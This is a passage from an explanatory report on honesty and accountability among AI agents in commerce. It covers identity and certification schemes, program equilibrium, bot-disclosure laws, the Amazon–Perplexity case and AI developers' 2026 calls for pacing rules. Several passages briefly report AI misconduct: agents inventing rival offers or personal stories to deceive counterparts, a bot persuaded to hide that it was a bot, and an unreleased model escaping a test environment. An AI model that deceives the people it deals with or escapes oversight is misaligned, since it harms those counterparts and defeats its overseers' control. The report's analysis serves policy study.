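These protocols record what a user has authorised her agent to buy, which matters to shops and banks. If she authorises it to spend up to $200 on a bicycle, the shop can prove that she agreed to the purchase, and she can dispute a charge of $300. But the record doesn't show whether her agent invented a rival offer to bring the price down, or whether the shop's agent invented another buyer to keep it up. A payment network could perhaps add rules about honesty, since it already decides which agents to approve and could withdraw approval from one that lies.

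The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents and control their access to company systems. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). One of them, The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), argued that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified information about its behaviour. The group wants agents to be required to hold a behavioural safety certificate, linked to insurance, before they do sensitive work.

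The table compares these schemes with the two research proposals.

| | Identity | Authority | Configuration | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDs proposed by Chan and colleagues | Yes | Optional | Optional | Optional, such as past incidents or test results |
| Tokens proposed by South and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Optional | Only with an added certificate |
| Agent Card | Provider's name | Login requirements only | Version and skills | No |
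| Signed web requests | A web address | No | No | No |
| Payment protocols | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Authority is easier to enforce than honesty because ordinary software can check it. South and colleagues recommend strict, machine-readable rules for what an agent can reach, such as a list of permitted files or a spending limit, because these hold even if someone tricks the agent. They consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to rely on alone. Some newer designs also take into account what an agent has already done. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one that keeps a history of each session and blocks forbidden combinations of actions. Such a system could stop a purchasing agent from placing the same order twice, but it couldn't check the agent's claim that "another supplier quoted me less" without knowing what other suppliers quoted.

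### Programs that read each other

In theory, players could do without certificates if each could read the other's program before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this case in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), where each player submits a program to play the game and each program receives the other's text.

Suppose both machine-parts firms submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, be restrained. Otherwise, be unrestrained." Both programs choose restraint and each firm gets 3, even though the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. If Firm B switches to any other program, Firm A's program becomes unrestrained and B gets at most 1. Neither firm can gain by switching, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even without a regulator, reputations or moral concerns.

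The arrangement is brittle, because one extra space in Firm B's program would make the two texts differ and both firms would get 1. Later researchers therefore wrote programs that respond to what the other program does. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed one that, roughly, is restrained straight away with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies the result.

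When two such programs, A and B, meet, A simulates B, which may simulate A, and so on. After 19 simulations on average, one of them chooses restraint without running another simulation, and every program up the chain copies it, so both firms always get 3. A program that always lies is met with restraint only 5% of the time and gets an average of 1.2. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) extends the method to games with more than two players and to a wider range of outcomes.

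Agents built on language models fall short of this ideal. Many builders keep their models secret, and even if a firm could download a model, nobody can reliably predict what it will write from the billions of numbers that make it up. Firm A could try to simulate Firm B's agent, but it would need B's instructions, which may contain the lowest price B would accept, and even a restrained agent may keep that price secret. The same model can also give different answers to the same message, so one honest simulation doesn't guarantee an honest negotiation.

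Tennenholtz's game also assumes that the program each player reads is the one that plays. In practice, Firm B could show Firm A one agent and send another. The firms could come closer to meeting this assumption by letting a neutral company host both agents, inspect their instructions in private and tell each firm only whether the other's agent had passed. They would then have to trust the host with their price limits.

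### Who applies for a certificate

Firms that plan to cheat may want a certificate more than honest firms do. Suppose firms deal honestly with certified agents and lie to all others. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, an uncertified firm gets 1 per deal, while a certified firm gets 3 if it is honest and 5 if it lies. The certificate is therefore worth 2 to an honest firm and 4 to a liar. If it costs 3 per deal and the certifier checks nothing, only liars will buy it, an outcome economists call *adverse selection*.

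Something like this may have happened with the seals that websites once displayed to show that they respected privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. The data came from more than 500,000 leading websites and from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for problems such as spyware and spam. In an earlier version of the analysis, 5.4% of certified sites were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's standards (Edelman, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*).

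TRUSTe (2006) rejected this conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures show that TRUSTe turned some applicants away, but not that it turned away the right ones. However, its seal concerned privacy, so a site could have met TRUSTe's standards and still failed SiteAdvisor's tests for other reasons. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

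The numbers are less bad for assurance than they first appear, because just over 5% of the certified sites were untrustworthy by this measure. A visitor with a belief threshold of one half could reasonably have trusted them. But the same visitor could also have trusted uncertified sites, and would have been wrong to prefer certified ones. In a market where most agents lie, a seal this weak could do more harm, because honest firms might trust only certified agents.

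A certificate for agents might attract better applicants if enough owners value mutual restraint for its own sake. If they value it at 6, as in the assurance game, an honest owner gains 5 from the certificate and a selfish liar gains 4. A fee between 4 and 5 would keep the liars out without any checks. But the certifier would have to know how much its customers value mutual restraint, and a firm under pressure from competitors may not be able to pay that much.

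### Audits, liability and revocation

Audits can reverse the selection. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma an audit catches 60% of dishonest applicants, who still have to pay the fee. The certificate is then worth an average of 1.6 to a liar but still 2 to an honest firm, so a fee between those amounts attracts only honest firms. With these payoffs, such a fee exists only if the audit catches more than half the liars. There is some support for stricter checks in Edelman's comparison of seals, where Edelman reports that certification by BBBOnline, a competitor of TRUSTe with somewhat stricter requirements, had positive but limited value.

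An audit before certification can't detect later changes to the agent's instructions, so the evaluator would also have to send unannounced test buyers, as a regulator might.

The evaluator needs a reason to do all this, because the firms it is supposed to catch pay its fees. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that certifiers could be incompetent, captured by the firms they certify, or idle. They cite evidence that TRUSTe often carried out no checks. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. That is less than $200 per skipped review, possibly less than a thorough review would have cost.

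Making certifiers liable to victims would give them a stronger incentive to check agents carefully. Suppose an audit costs $500, one applicant in ten is dishonest, and each dishonest agent that gets a certificate causes $20,000 in losses. A certifier that skips the audit saves $500 but pays an average of $2,000 in damages, so it does better to audit. If victims can prove only a fifth of their losses, the average falls to $400 and skipping the audit becomes cheaper. An insurer that covered those losses would have a similar reason to check agents carefully.

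Certifiers can also lose the trust of everyone who relies on them. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates to websites, and created false certificates for Google and others. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and it went bankrupt within weeks. The penalty was severe because a handful of browser makers could impose it on behalf of nearly all web users. AI agents have no equivalent of these browser makers yet, so each firm would have to decide for itself when to stop trusting an evaluator.

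The threat of revocation can keep a certified firm honest even if the evaluator misses most lies, provided the firm expects enough future business. Suppose the firm has a 90% chance of another deal after each one, and gets only 1 from every later deal if it loses its certificate. In the prisoner's dilemma, honesty then earns more than constant lying if each lie has more than a one-in-nine chance of getting the certificate revoked. If the chance of another deal is 99%, that threshold falls to one in 99.

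However, revocation does not deter a firm that can get a new certificate under another name. Identity schemes don't verify honesty, but they help here because an evaluator that knows which company is responsible for an agent can refuse to certify that company again. A web address would not be enough, since Meunier and Major's draft lets an agent change its address at any time. Even a registered company may not be enough if its owners can cheaply set up another, so the evaluator may need to know who the owners are.

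## Do laws that make bots identify themselves work as a common floor?

California, Utah, Maine and the European Union all require some bots to tell people that they are bots, and unlike certification, these laws are not optional for firms. This is the clearest legal duty that already protects those an agent deals with. In Anthropic's staff market, an agent claimed to be moving house, which might have breached this duty if the reader had been a customer who thought a person was writing.

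A duty for bots to identify themselves would be a mandated floor if it applied to every principal's agent, but the floor would be low because the duty forbids only one kind of deception.

### The price of admitting to be a bot

The best-known measurement of how much disclosure reduces sales predates chatbots that run on large language models. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Bots that did not disclose that they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, to slightly below the level of the inexperienced workers.

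Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was no less competent. The loss was smaller when the bot identified itself later in the call, or when the customer had used AI before.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) found a similar cost in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They told some participants the truth about whether their partner was a bot and misled others. Bots that people took for humans were better than real humans at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew they were bots. The bias against bots persisted even after people had seen them cooperate. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* suggests that help desks run by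 bots might also work faster if the bots could pose as humans.

There is little recent evidence on whether this penalty has lasted. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. When the chatbot that called them disclosed its identity, the drivers' response rate fell by about 11%. Making the bot sound more human raised it.

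The loss may be 11% rather than 80% because a driver who hangs up can miss a paying job, while someone who hangs up on a salesperson usually loses nothing. The smaller loss therefore doesn't mean that people have grown used to bots. The paper's manuscript number also dates from 2022, so the calls probably took place before most people had tried ChatGPT. The experiment with 1,152 people is more encouraging, because AI agents that acted fairly drew as much cooperation as human partners did. Once people know they are dealing with an AI, the penalty may therefore depend on how it behaves.

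A shop would probably lose fewer sales by disclosing its bot if the law required every shop to do so, because customers who dislike bots could no longer switch to a rival whose bot passes for a person. Suppose two shops each have a bot that can sell to 100 customers if they take it for a person. A shop that discloses loses 80 of these customers at first. If the other shop's bot still passes for a person, 60 of the 80 buy there instead. If both shops disclose, 50 of each shop's 80 end up buying from its bot after all. The table shows each shop's sales.

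| | Shop B discloses | Shop B doesn't disclose |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A discloses** | 70, 70 | 20, 160 |
| **Shop A doesn't disclose** | 160, 20 | 100, 100 |

A shop loses 80 sales if it discloses alone and 30 if both shops disclose. The game is still a deadlock (T > P > R > S), like the one between the two shops that earned more when both deceived their customers. Neither shop would disclose even if it were sure the other would, and both would vote against a law requiring disclosure.

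Both shops would support such a law if general disclosure brought each of them more than 30 new customers, perhaps people who ignore every sales message because they can't tell who or what is sending it. If each shop gained fewer, the law would have to force them to disclose for the customers' sake.

### Four disclosure laws

The table compares the four laws as they stood in December 2026.

| | California | Utah | Maine | European Union |
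|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it binds** | Anyone using a bot online | Suppliers dealing with consumers, and licensed professionals | Anyone using a chatbot to trade with consumers | Builders of AI systems that interact directly with people |
| **What triggers the duty** | Intent to deceive in order to win a sale or a vote | A clear question from the consumer or, for professionals, a high-risk interaction | A risk that a reasonable consumer would take the bot for a person | Direct interaction with a person |
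| **Main exceptions** | Service providers of online platforms | Bots that identify themselves at the start and throughout | None in the section itself | Obvious cases, and criminal investigations authorised by law |
| **Highest ordinary fine** | $2,500 per violation | $2,500 per violation | $1,000 per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| **In force since** | July 2019 | May 2025 | September 2025 | August 2026 |

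California's law was the first of its kind in the United States, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (2019) applies only if a bot's user intends to mislead someone about what the bot is in order to deceive that person about the content of the message. A sales bot that calls itself Anna but describes a bicycle accurately may therefore be legal.

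The definitions narrow the law further. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account where all or substantially all of the posts are not the result of a person. An account that a bot shares with a human employee may fall outside this definition, and sales calls like those in Luo and colleagues' experiment would not count as online. The exemption for platforms' service providers comes from another section, which Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) summarizes. Section 17941 sets no fine. The $2,500 fine comes from the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to an unsigned compliance guide, *Disclosure Requirements*.

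A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have removed the test of intent. The amended bill would have required any bot that people could reasonably mistake for a human to identify itself at first contact and answer truthfully if asked, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) shows that the bill stalled in committee in August 2025.

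Two civil liberties groups had objected. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that requiring all bots to identify themselves, including harmless ones, would violate the constitutional right to free speech. Oakland Privacy wanted to protect anonymity online, since whistleblowers might one day use bots to publish what they know. The committee's staff replied that the output of generative AI is only loosely connected to any human's speech, but conceded that the requirement might infringe someone's rights in some cases. A broader disclosure law in the United States would probably have to withstand the free speech argument in court.

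Under the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a supplier in most cases has to disclose only after a customer clearly and unambiguously asks whether they are dealing with a human or AI. Customers whom a bot has completely fooled will not think to ask. A shop can also delay disclosure until someone asks, and the 2019 sales experiment suggests that late disclosure loses fewer sales than early disclosure.

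The rule is stricter for licensed professionals, who must disclose AI use at the start of high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical advice or financial data. The chapter replaced the Utah Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), and legislators amended its definitions in 2026.

Maine's law is simpler and broader. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) applies whenever a chatbot might lead a reasonable consumer to believe that it is human, whatever its user intended. The law took effect on 16 September 2025, according to Ungovr's *Maine* (2026). Both consumers and the state's attorney general can sue, according to the law firm Verrill (2025), which advises companies to disclose the chatbot at the start of a call.

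The federal government could still override these three laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the laws remain binding unless Congress or a court overrides them.

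In Europe, the duty comes from Article 50(1) of the AI Act. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that this duty took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, even though the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later.

The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on it in July that deal directly with agents. An agent that books, negotiates or buys things must tell the people it deals with that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. If its builder can't predict whether it will meet a person, it must disclose this wherever such a meeting is reasonably likely. Neither a notice in the terms and conditions nor a vague label such as "assistant" is enough. The exception for obvious cases applies only when an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt that the agent is artificial.

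The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *You Talkin’ to Me* that the act itself doesn't mention agents. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with AI, and the duty to name the principal appears in the Commission's guidelines. A court could read the article more narrowly than the Commission does.

### Gaps in the floor

A floor protects an honest firm only if it also binds the firm's rivals. Maine's law does this reasonably well for shops, since every shop that uses a chatbot with consumers has the same duty. But neither Maine's law nor Utah's binds a consumer's agent. Someone buying a bicycle in Maine could have an agent pose as human when it writes to the shop's staff, even though the shop's own bot has to identify itself to the buyer.

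The European duty covers both sides because it falls on builders. Someone who uses an agent for private shopping has no duty under the act, but the agent's builder does. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty also binds builders outside the EU if their systems' output is used there. Free and open-source systems are not exempt.

A firm that only deploys someone else's agent has no duty under Article 50(1). If the firm made the agent pass for human, the builder might be liable for a design that allowed this, while the firm would be liable only under other laws, such as consumer protection law.

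None of the laws does much to make agents identify themselves to other agents. Utah's law protects individuals, and Maine's protects consumers. The European guidelines exclude background exchanges between AI systems if the output is not intended to reach a person. Firm A's purchasing agent and Firm B's sales agent could therefore bargain without either having to identify itself. If Firm B's agent also wrote to an employee of Firm A, the European duty would apply to that message.

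California's law might cover slightly more cases, because its definition of a "person" includes corporations. Firm A could argue that a bot misled the company by deceiving its purchasing agent. But a court would have to accept that a company can hold a false belief through its software, and Firm A would still have to prove intent. As more deals have agents on both sides, disclosure laws will cover a smaller share of commerce.

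Breaches can also be hard to detect. The California committee cites a study of 1,000 people, most of whom could not tell bots' social media posts from those of real people. Utah's rule is the easiest to check, since an inspector can ask a clear question and keep a record of the answer. But if the answer is a denial, the inspector must still find out whether a person wrote it, which may require the company's records. The committee also describes a test in which the magazine *WIRED* easily got a customer service bot from Bland AI to agree to hide from a patient that it was a bot.

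How often regulators need to catch a breach depends on how much the breach earns. Suppose a bot makes an extra $4 per conversation on average by passing for a person. A $2,500 fine outweighs that gain if more than one in 625 such conversations leads to a fine. With a $1,000 fine, the rate has to be more than one in 250. A shop whose bot holds thousands of conversations a day could stay below both rates if inspectors visited once a year and fined it for a single conversation. But if they used its records to fine it for every breach, one inspection could ruin it.

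The European fines can be much larger. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Regulators can take a small company's size into account. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and Ropes & Gray warn that these authorities may interpret the duty differently. A firm could then face a stricter regulator than its competitor in another country.

There is little evidence so far that violators face a real threat of punishment. When the California committee reviewed the state's law in 2025, six years after it took effect, its analysis mentioned nobody who had paid a penalty under the law and proposed adding an express enforcement mechanism. Europe's disclosure duty had been in force for only four months by December 2026, which left little time to investigate and fine a company. Many firms may comply voluntarily, since a line at the top of a chat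 window takes almost no effort to write. But a law without inspections is least likely to stop the firms with the most to gain from hiding their bots.

### Amazon and the shopping agent

A more drastic drawback of disclosure is that the other party may refuse to deal with the agent at all. A lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity concerns this problem. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. When the user asks for something from Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the court opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

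Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity then declined to use a *user-agent string* that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. A user-agent string is a line of text that tells a website what software is visiting. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. It alleged that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

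In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned that order on 4 August. It held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and sent the case back, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the appeals court rejected another Amazon request to bar the assistant.

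The August ruling does not establish that agents may hide what they are. The judges limited it to the facts before them and set no broader principle about AI agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. They were deciding who had gained access to Amazon's computers, not what an agent owes the party it deals with. The four disclosure laws would not easily settle that question either, because they protect people and the assistant deals mainly with a website.

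A builder, though, has an incentive not to label its agent. If Perplexity labelled its assistant and a competitor did not, Amazon could block Perplexity's assistant and unknowingly serve the competitor's. Users who wanted to shop at Amazon would choose the competitor. A rule that made both companies label their agents would remove the competitor's advantage, but Amazon could block both, leaving each company worse off than if neither agent were labelled. This is the same deadlock as in the two-shop example, with Amazon in place of the customers who dislike bots.

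In Ao and Wu's model, the right to refuse a deal helped restrained agents because principals used it against unrestrained ones. But a store that refuses every agent it can identify shuts out the agents that are honest about being agents. Builders would have less reason to resist labeling their agents if stores could block an agent for misconduct but not simply for being an agent.

Amazon has reasons for wanting to know when a visitor is an AI agent. According to EMARKETER, Amazon argued that the assistant made shopping worse and created privacy risks, and that AI visits force it to filter out false advertising views before charging advertisers. A rule that required stores to admit labelled agents would have to deal with those problems.

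### What a bot may do once it has identified itself

The machine-parts firms already know they are dealing with each other's agents, so a disclosure law changes none of their payoffs. Firm B's agent can announce that it is an AI acting for Firm B, falsely claim to have another buyer, and still earn 5 from an honest counterpart.

Firm A also can't tell from the label whether the agent is restrained, because honest and dishonest agents carry the same one. If 40% of sales agents are restrained, so are 40% of the agents that introduce themselves as AI, and Firm A's belief is still below its threshold of one half. Disclosing whom the agent acts for, as the European guidelines require, is more useful, because Firm A can then look up Firm B's record and more easily complain or sue after a lie.

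A label may make people more wary. A buyer who knows that a bot is writing might check its claim that only two bicycles are left, and lose less money to a dishonest shop. But she would probably also doubt an honest shop's bot, and that shop would lose sales it deserved. A shop that loses customers because it disclosed its bot might also put more pressure on those who remain.

Laws that make bots identify themselves also leave skilled bargaining legal. In Anthropic's staff market, a buyer notified that both sides were using AI would still not have known whether the seller's model was stronger than hers.

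Other laws do restrict what a bot says after it has identified itself. In California, disclosure protects the bot's user only from liability under the bot law, so the state's rules on false advertising still apply. Utah's chapter also bars a company from blaming its AI for a false statement as a defense to a consumer protection claim. In the EU, a directive on unfair commercial practices bans businesses from misleading consumers about the main characteristics of a product.

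These consumer laws mainly protect buyers from sellers. A buyer's agent that invents a rival offer to save $10 on a used bicycle may be committing fraud under general law, but few sellers would go to court over $10. The agent would comply with all four disclosure laws if it first said it was an AI and, in Europe, named the buyer.

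## Why do some firms ask for rules that bind themselves and their rivals?

Businesses usually resist rules like the four disclosure laws, but a firm sometimes asks lawmakers to restrict its whole industry, itself included. Companies that build the most capable AI models did so repeatedly in 2026. One explanation, from the assurance-game view, is that a law can assure a firm that rivals it doesn't trust will also show restraint. But a firm can also want such a law for less cooperative reasons.

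### Three reasons to want a rule

A firm in an assurance game asks for a law because it isn't sure that its rivals will restrain themselves without one. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would prefer to exploit its rivals' restraint, but it would still rather have a law that binds everyone than no law.

A third kind of firm wants the rule because it will hurt rivals more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) explains how this can be profitable. Suppose a new law requires every parts supplier to have its sales agents audited each year, at a cost of $2 million per supplier. That is $0.40 per part for a supplier that sells 5 million parts a year, and $10 per part for one that sells 200,000. If some small suppliers close and the market price rises by $1, the large supplier takes in an extra $5 million on the same sales and is $3 million better off after paying for its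 audit. It gains whenever the price rises by more than its own audit cost per part, even if the audits make no agent more honest.

The US Supreme Court considered an alleged example in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). A small coal company accused the miners' union and the large coal companies of imposing high wages across the industry to drive small mines out of business. The large companies had more machinery and could better afford the wages. According to the small company, they had also lobbied the Secretary of Labor to set a minimum wage for companies selling coal to a major federal buyer.

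Such motives can be hard to spot because other people often support the same rule for better reasons. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is named after two groups that favored laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited when the legal shops closed. A politician who backed the laws could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' moral reasons.

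### What a firm's conduct can reveal

All three kinds of firm would vote for a universal rule, so a request for one doesn't show which kind of firm is asking. Three other things a firm does are better evidence of its kind.

| | Wants assurance | Would cheat if it could | Wants rivals to pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restraint before the rule** | Some, if it hopes rivals will follow | Only what pays anyway | Likely, if restraint is cheap for it |
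| **Enforcement** | Accepts real checks on itself | Wants strict checks on rivals and weak ones on itself | Favours checks with high fixed costs |
| **Exemptions** | Doesn't seek one for itself | Seeks one for itself | Opposes them for smaller rivals |

The best evidence that a firm wants assurance about its rivals is that it accepts costly restraint before a rule requires it. A firm that would rather cheat has no reason to do this except to improve its reputation. Waiting for the rule is only weak evidence that a firm would rather cheat, because a firm willing to cooperate if its rivals do will also wait if it expects them to cheat.

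Support for strict enforcement doesn't reliably separate the first two kinds of firm either. A firm that would like to cheat but can't get an exemption still needs enforcement to hold its rivals to the rule. Its support for inspections and fines does show that it wants the rule to work, which signing a vague statement would not.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont had sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) since the 1930s, and they were widely used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply at the time. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but it then spent most of the next decade opposing new limits. Around 1980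 it cut back its search for substitutes, which would have cost more than CFCs and found few buyers while CFCs were legal.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but most European countries did not, so American producers lost sales that their European rivals kept. The American producer DuPont therefore had good reason to prefer an international rule to another American one, and in September 1986 it announced its support for international limits. A year later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

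On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in CFCs. Eleven days later, a NASA-led panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely, going further than the Montreal Protocol required. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, roughly 2% of the company's sales.

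James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw a chance to profit from a ban on CFCs. Many companies could make CFCs, which were a cheap commodity, but substitutes needed expensive research. DuPont spent about $30 million on that research in 1988. If a substitute sold for three times the price of CFCs and kept half the volume, sales of $600 million would rise to $900 million. This could happen only if a law first removed CFCs from the market.

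DuPont's refusal to cut production alone and its opposition to rules that would have left European rivals free fit all three explanations. Its inaction in the early 1980s fits less well with a wish for assurance, because a firm that lacked only assurance would have pressed for an international limit and kept looking for substitutes. However, DuPont didn't gain a long lead over its rivals, since the British company ICI was selling one of the main substitutes by the end of 1990.

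The protocol worked, whatever DuPont's motives were. Governments tightened it several times, and industrial countries had almost stopped making CFCs by 1996. Once a law binds everyone and regulators enforce it, compliance no longer depends on why its supporters wanted it. Their motives matter more while lawmakers are writing the rule, because a firm that wants to hurt its rivals will ask for different details than one that doesn't.

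### What AI developers asked for in 2026

According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause its work if it could verify that other leading developers had done the same. A conditional cooperator would give this answer to the third question of the test for free-riding, though Anthropic gave up nothing by saying so. The same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

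On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, especially if AI systems begin to design their own successors. It did not yet ask any company to slow down. Most of the signatories were employees speaking for themselves, so the petition is weak evidence of what their companies would accept. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

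Despite that headline, the situation Axios describes could equally be an assurance game. The petition refers to "intense competitive pressure", but that doesn't show whether a developer would still race if it were sure its rivals had slowed.

Amodei later made more specific proposals. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the access an employee has, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would add risk assessments, tests and a "speed limit" on the use of AI to improve AI.

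Under the proposed law, the government could block a model's release, or even its training, if its safeguards had not kept up with its abilities (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Companies that complied could still be sued for harm. A firm that wanted only to look responsible would have little reason to ask for a regulator that could block its main product.

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the memo does not specify where the first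 limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

Anthropic showed more support for enforcement than OpenAI in November, but the memo does not give OpenAI's whole position. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each proposed that independent outsiders test the most powerful models before release and that a single body set standards and restrict access to dangerous models. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, also called for common measurements and a shared system for reporting incidents.

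### What they did before any law

Anthropic has taken several steps without waiting for its rivals. The table compares these steps with what Amodei wants the law to require of every leading developer.

| | Anthropic alone | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait before a new model helps to build its successors** | 14 days | 60 to 90 days |
| **Outside evaluators with an employee's access** | Yes | Yes |
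| **Training** | Next model delayed by at least six weeks | A regulator could block it |
| **Release** | General release of new frontier models paused until safeguards against misuse improve | A regulator could block it |

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from work on its models' abilities to work on safety and security, and it is moving more than 100 others, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month gap.

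These steps are better evidence than the essays because Anthropic probably gave something up to take them. The assurance view would also predict the 14-day wait, since a conditional cooperator might take a small risk to encourage others and save the longer wait for a rule that binds everyone. But a company that mainly wanted a good reputation could also choose a wait that did it little harm and recommend a long one for all. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between the two waits to investors' pressure to keep up in the race. Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days before.

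Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice. Anthropic wanted the time to protect its next model from theft and improve the model's behaviour, which may have been worth doing for commercial reasons alone. Anthropic could reduce this doubt by extending the delay in January if a rival pulls ahead and Anthropic's safeguards still aren't ready.

OpenAI has also slowed down without a law. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from a test environment. In its November memo, OpenAI described a September pause that came "at a real competitive cost". The pauses show that OpenAI can bear some competitive loss alone. But a company whose own agents have just broken into other organisations' systems has several reasons to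 stop and fix the problem whatever its rivals do, so the pauses are weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to its rivals' restraint.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics of these requests see *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan an obvious case. He wrote that the proposed requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for companies that make many small, specialised models (VandeHei and Allen). This is Salop and Scheffman's argument applied to AI. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion and 25% for one with sales of $20 million.

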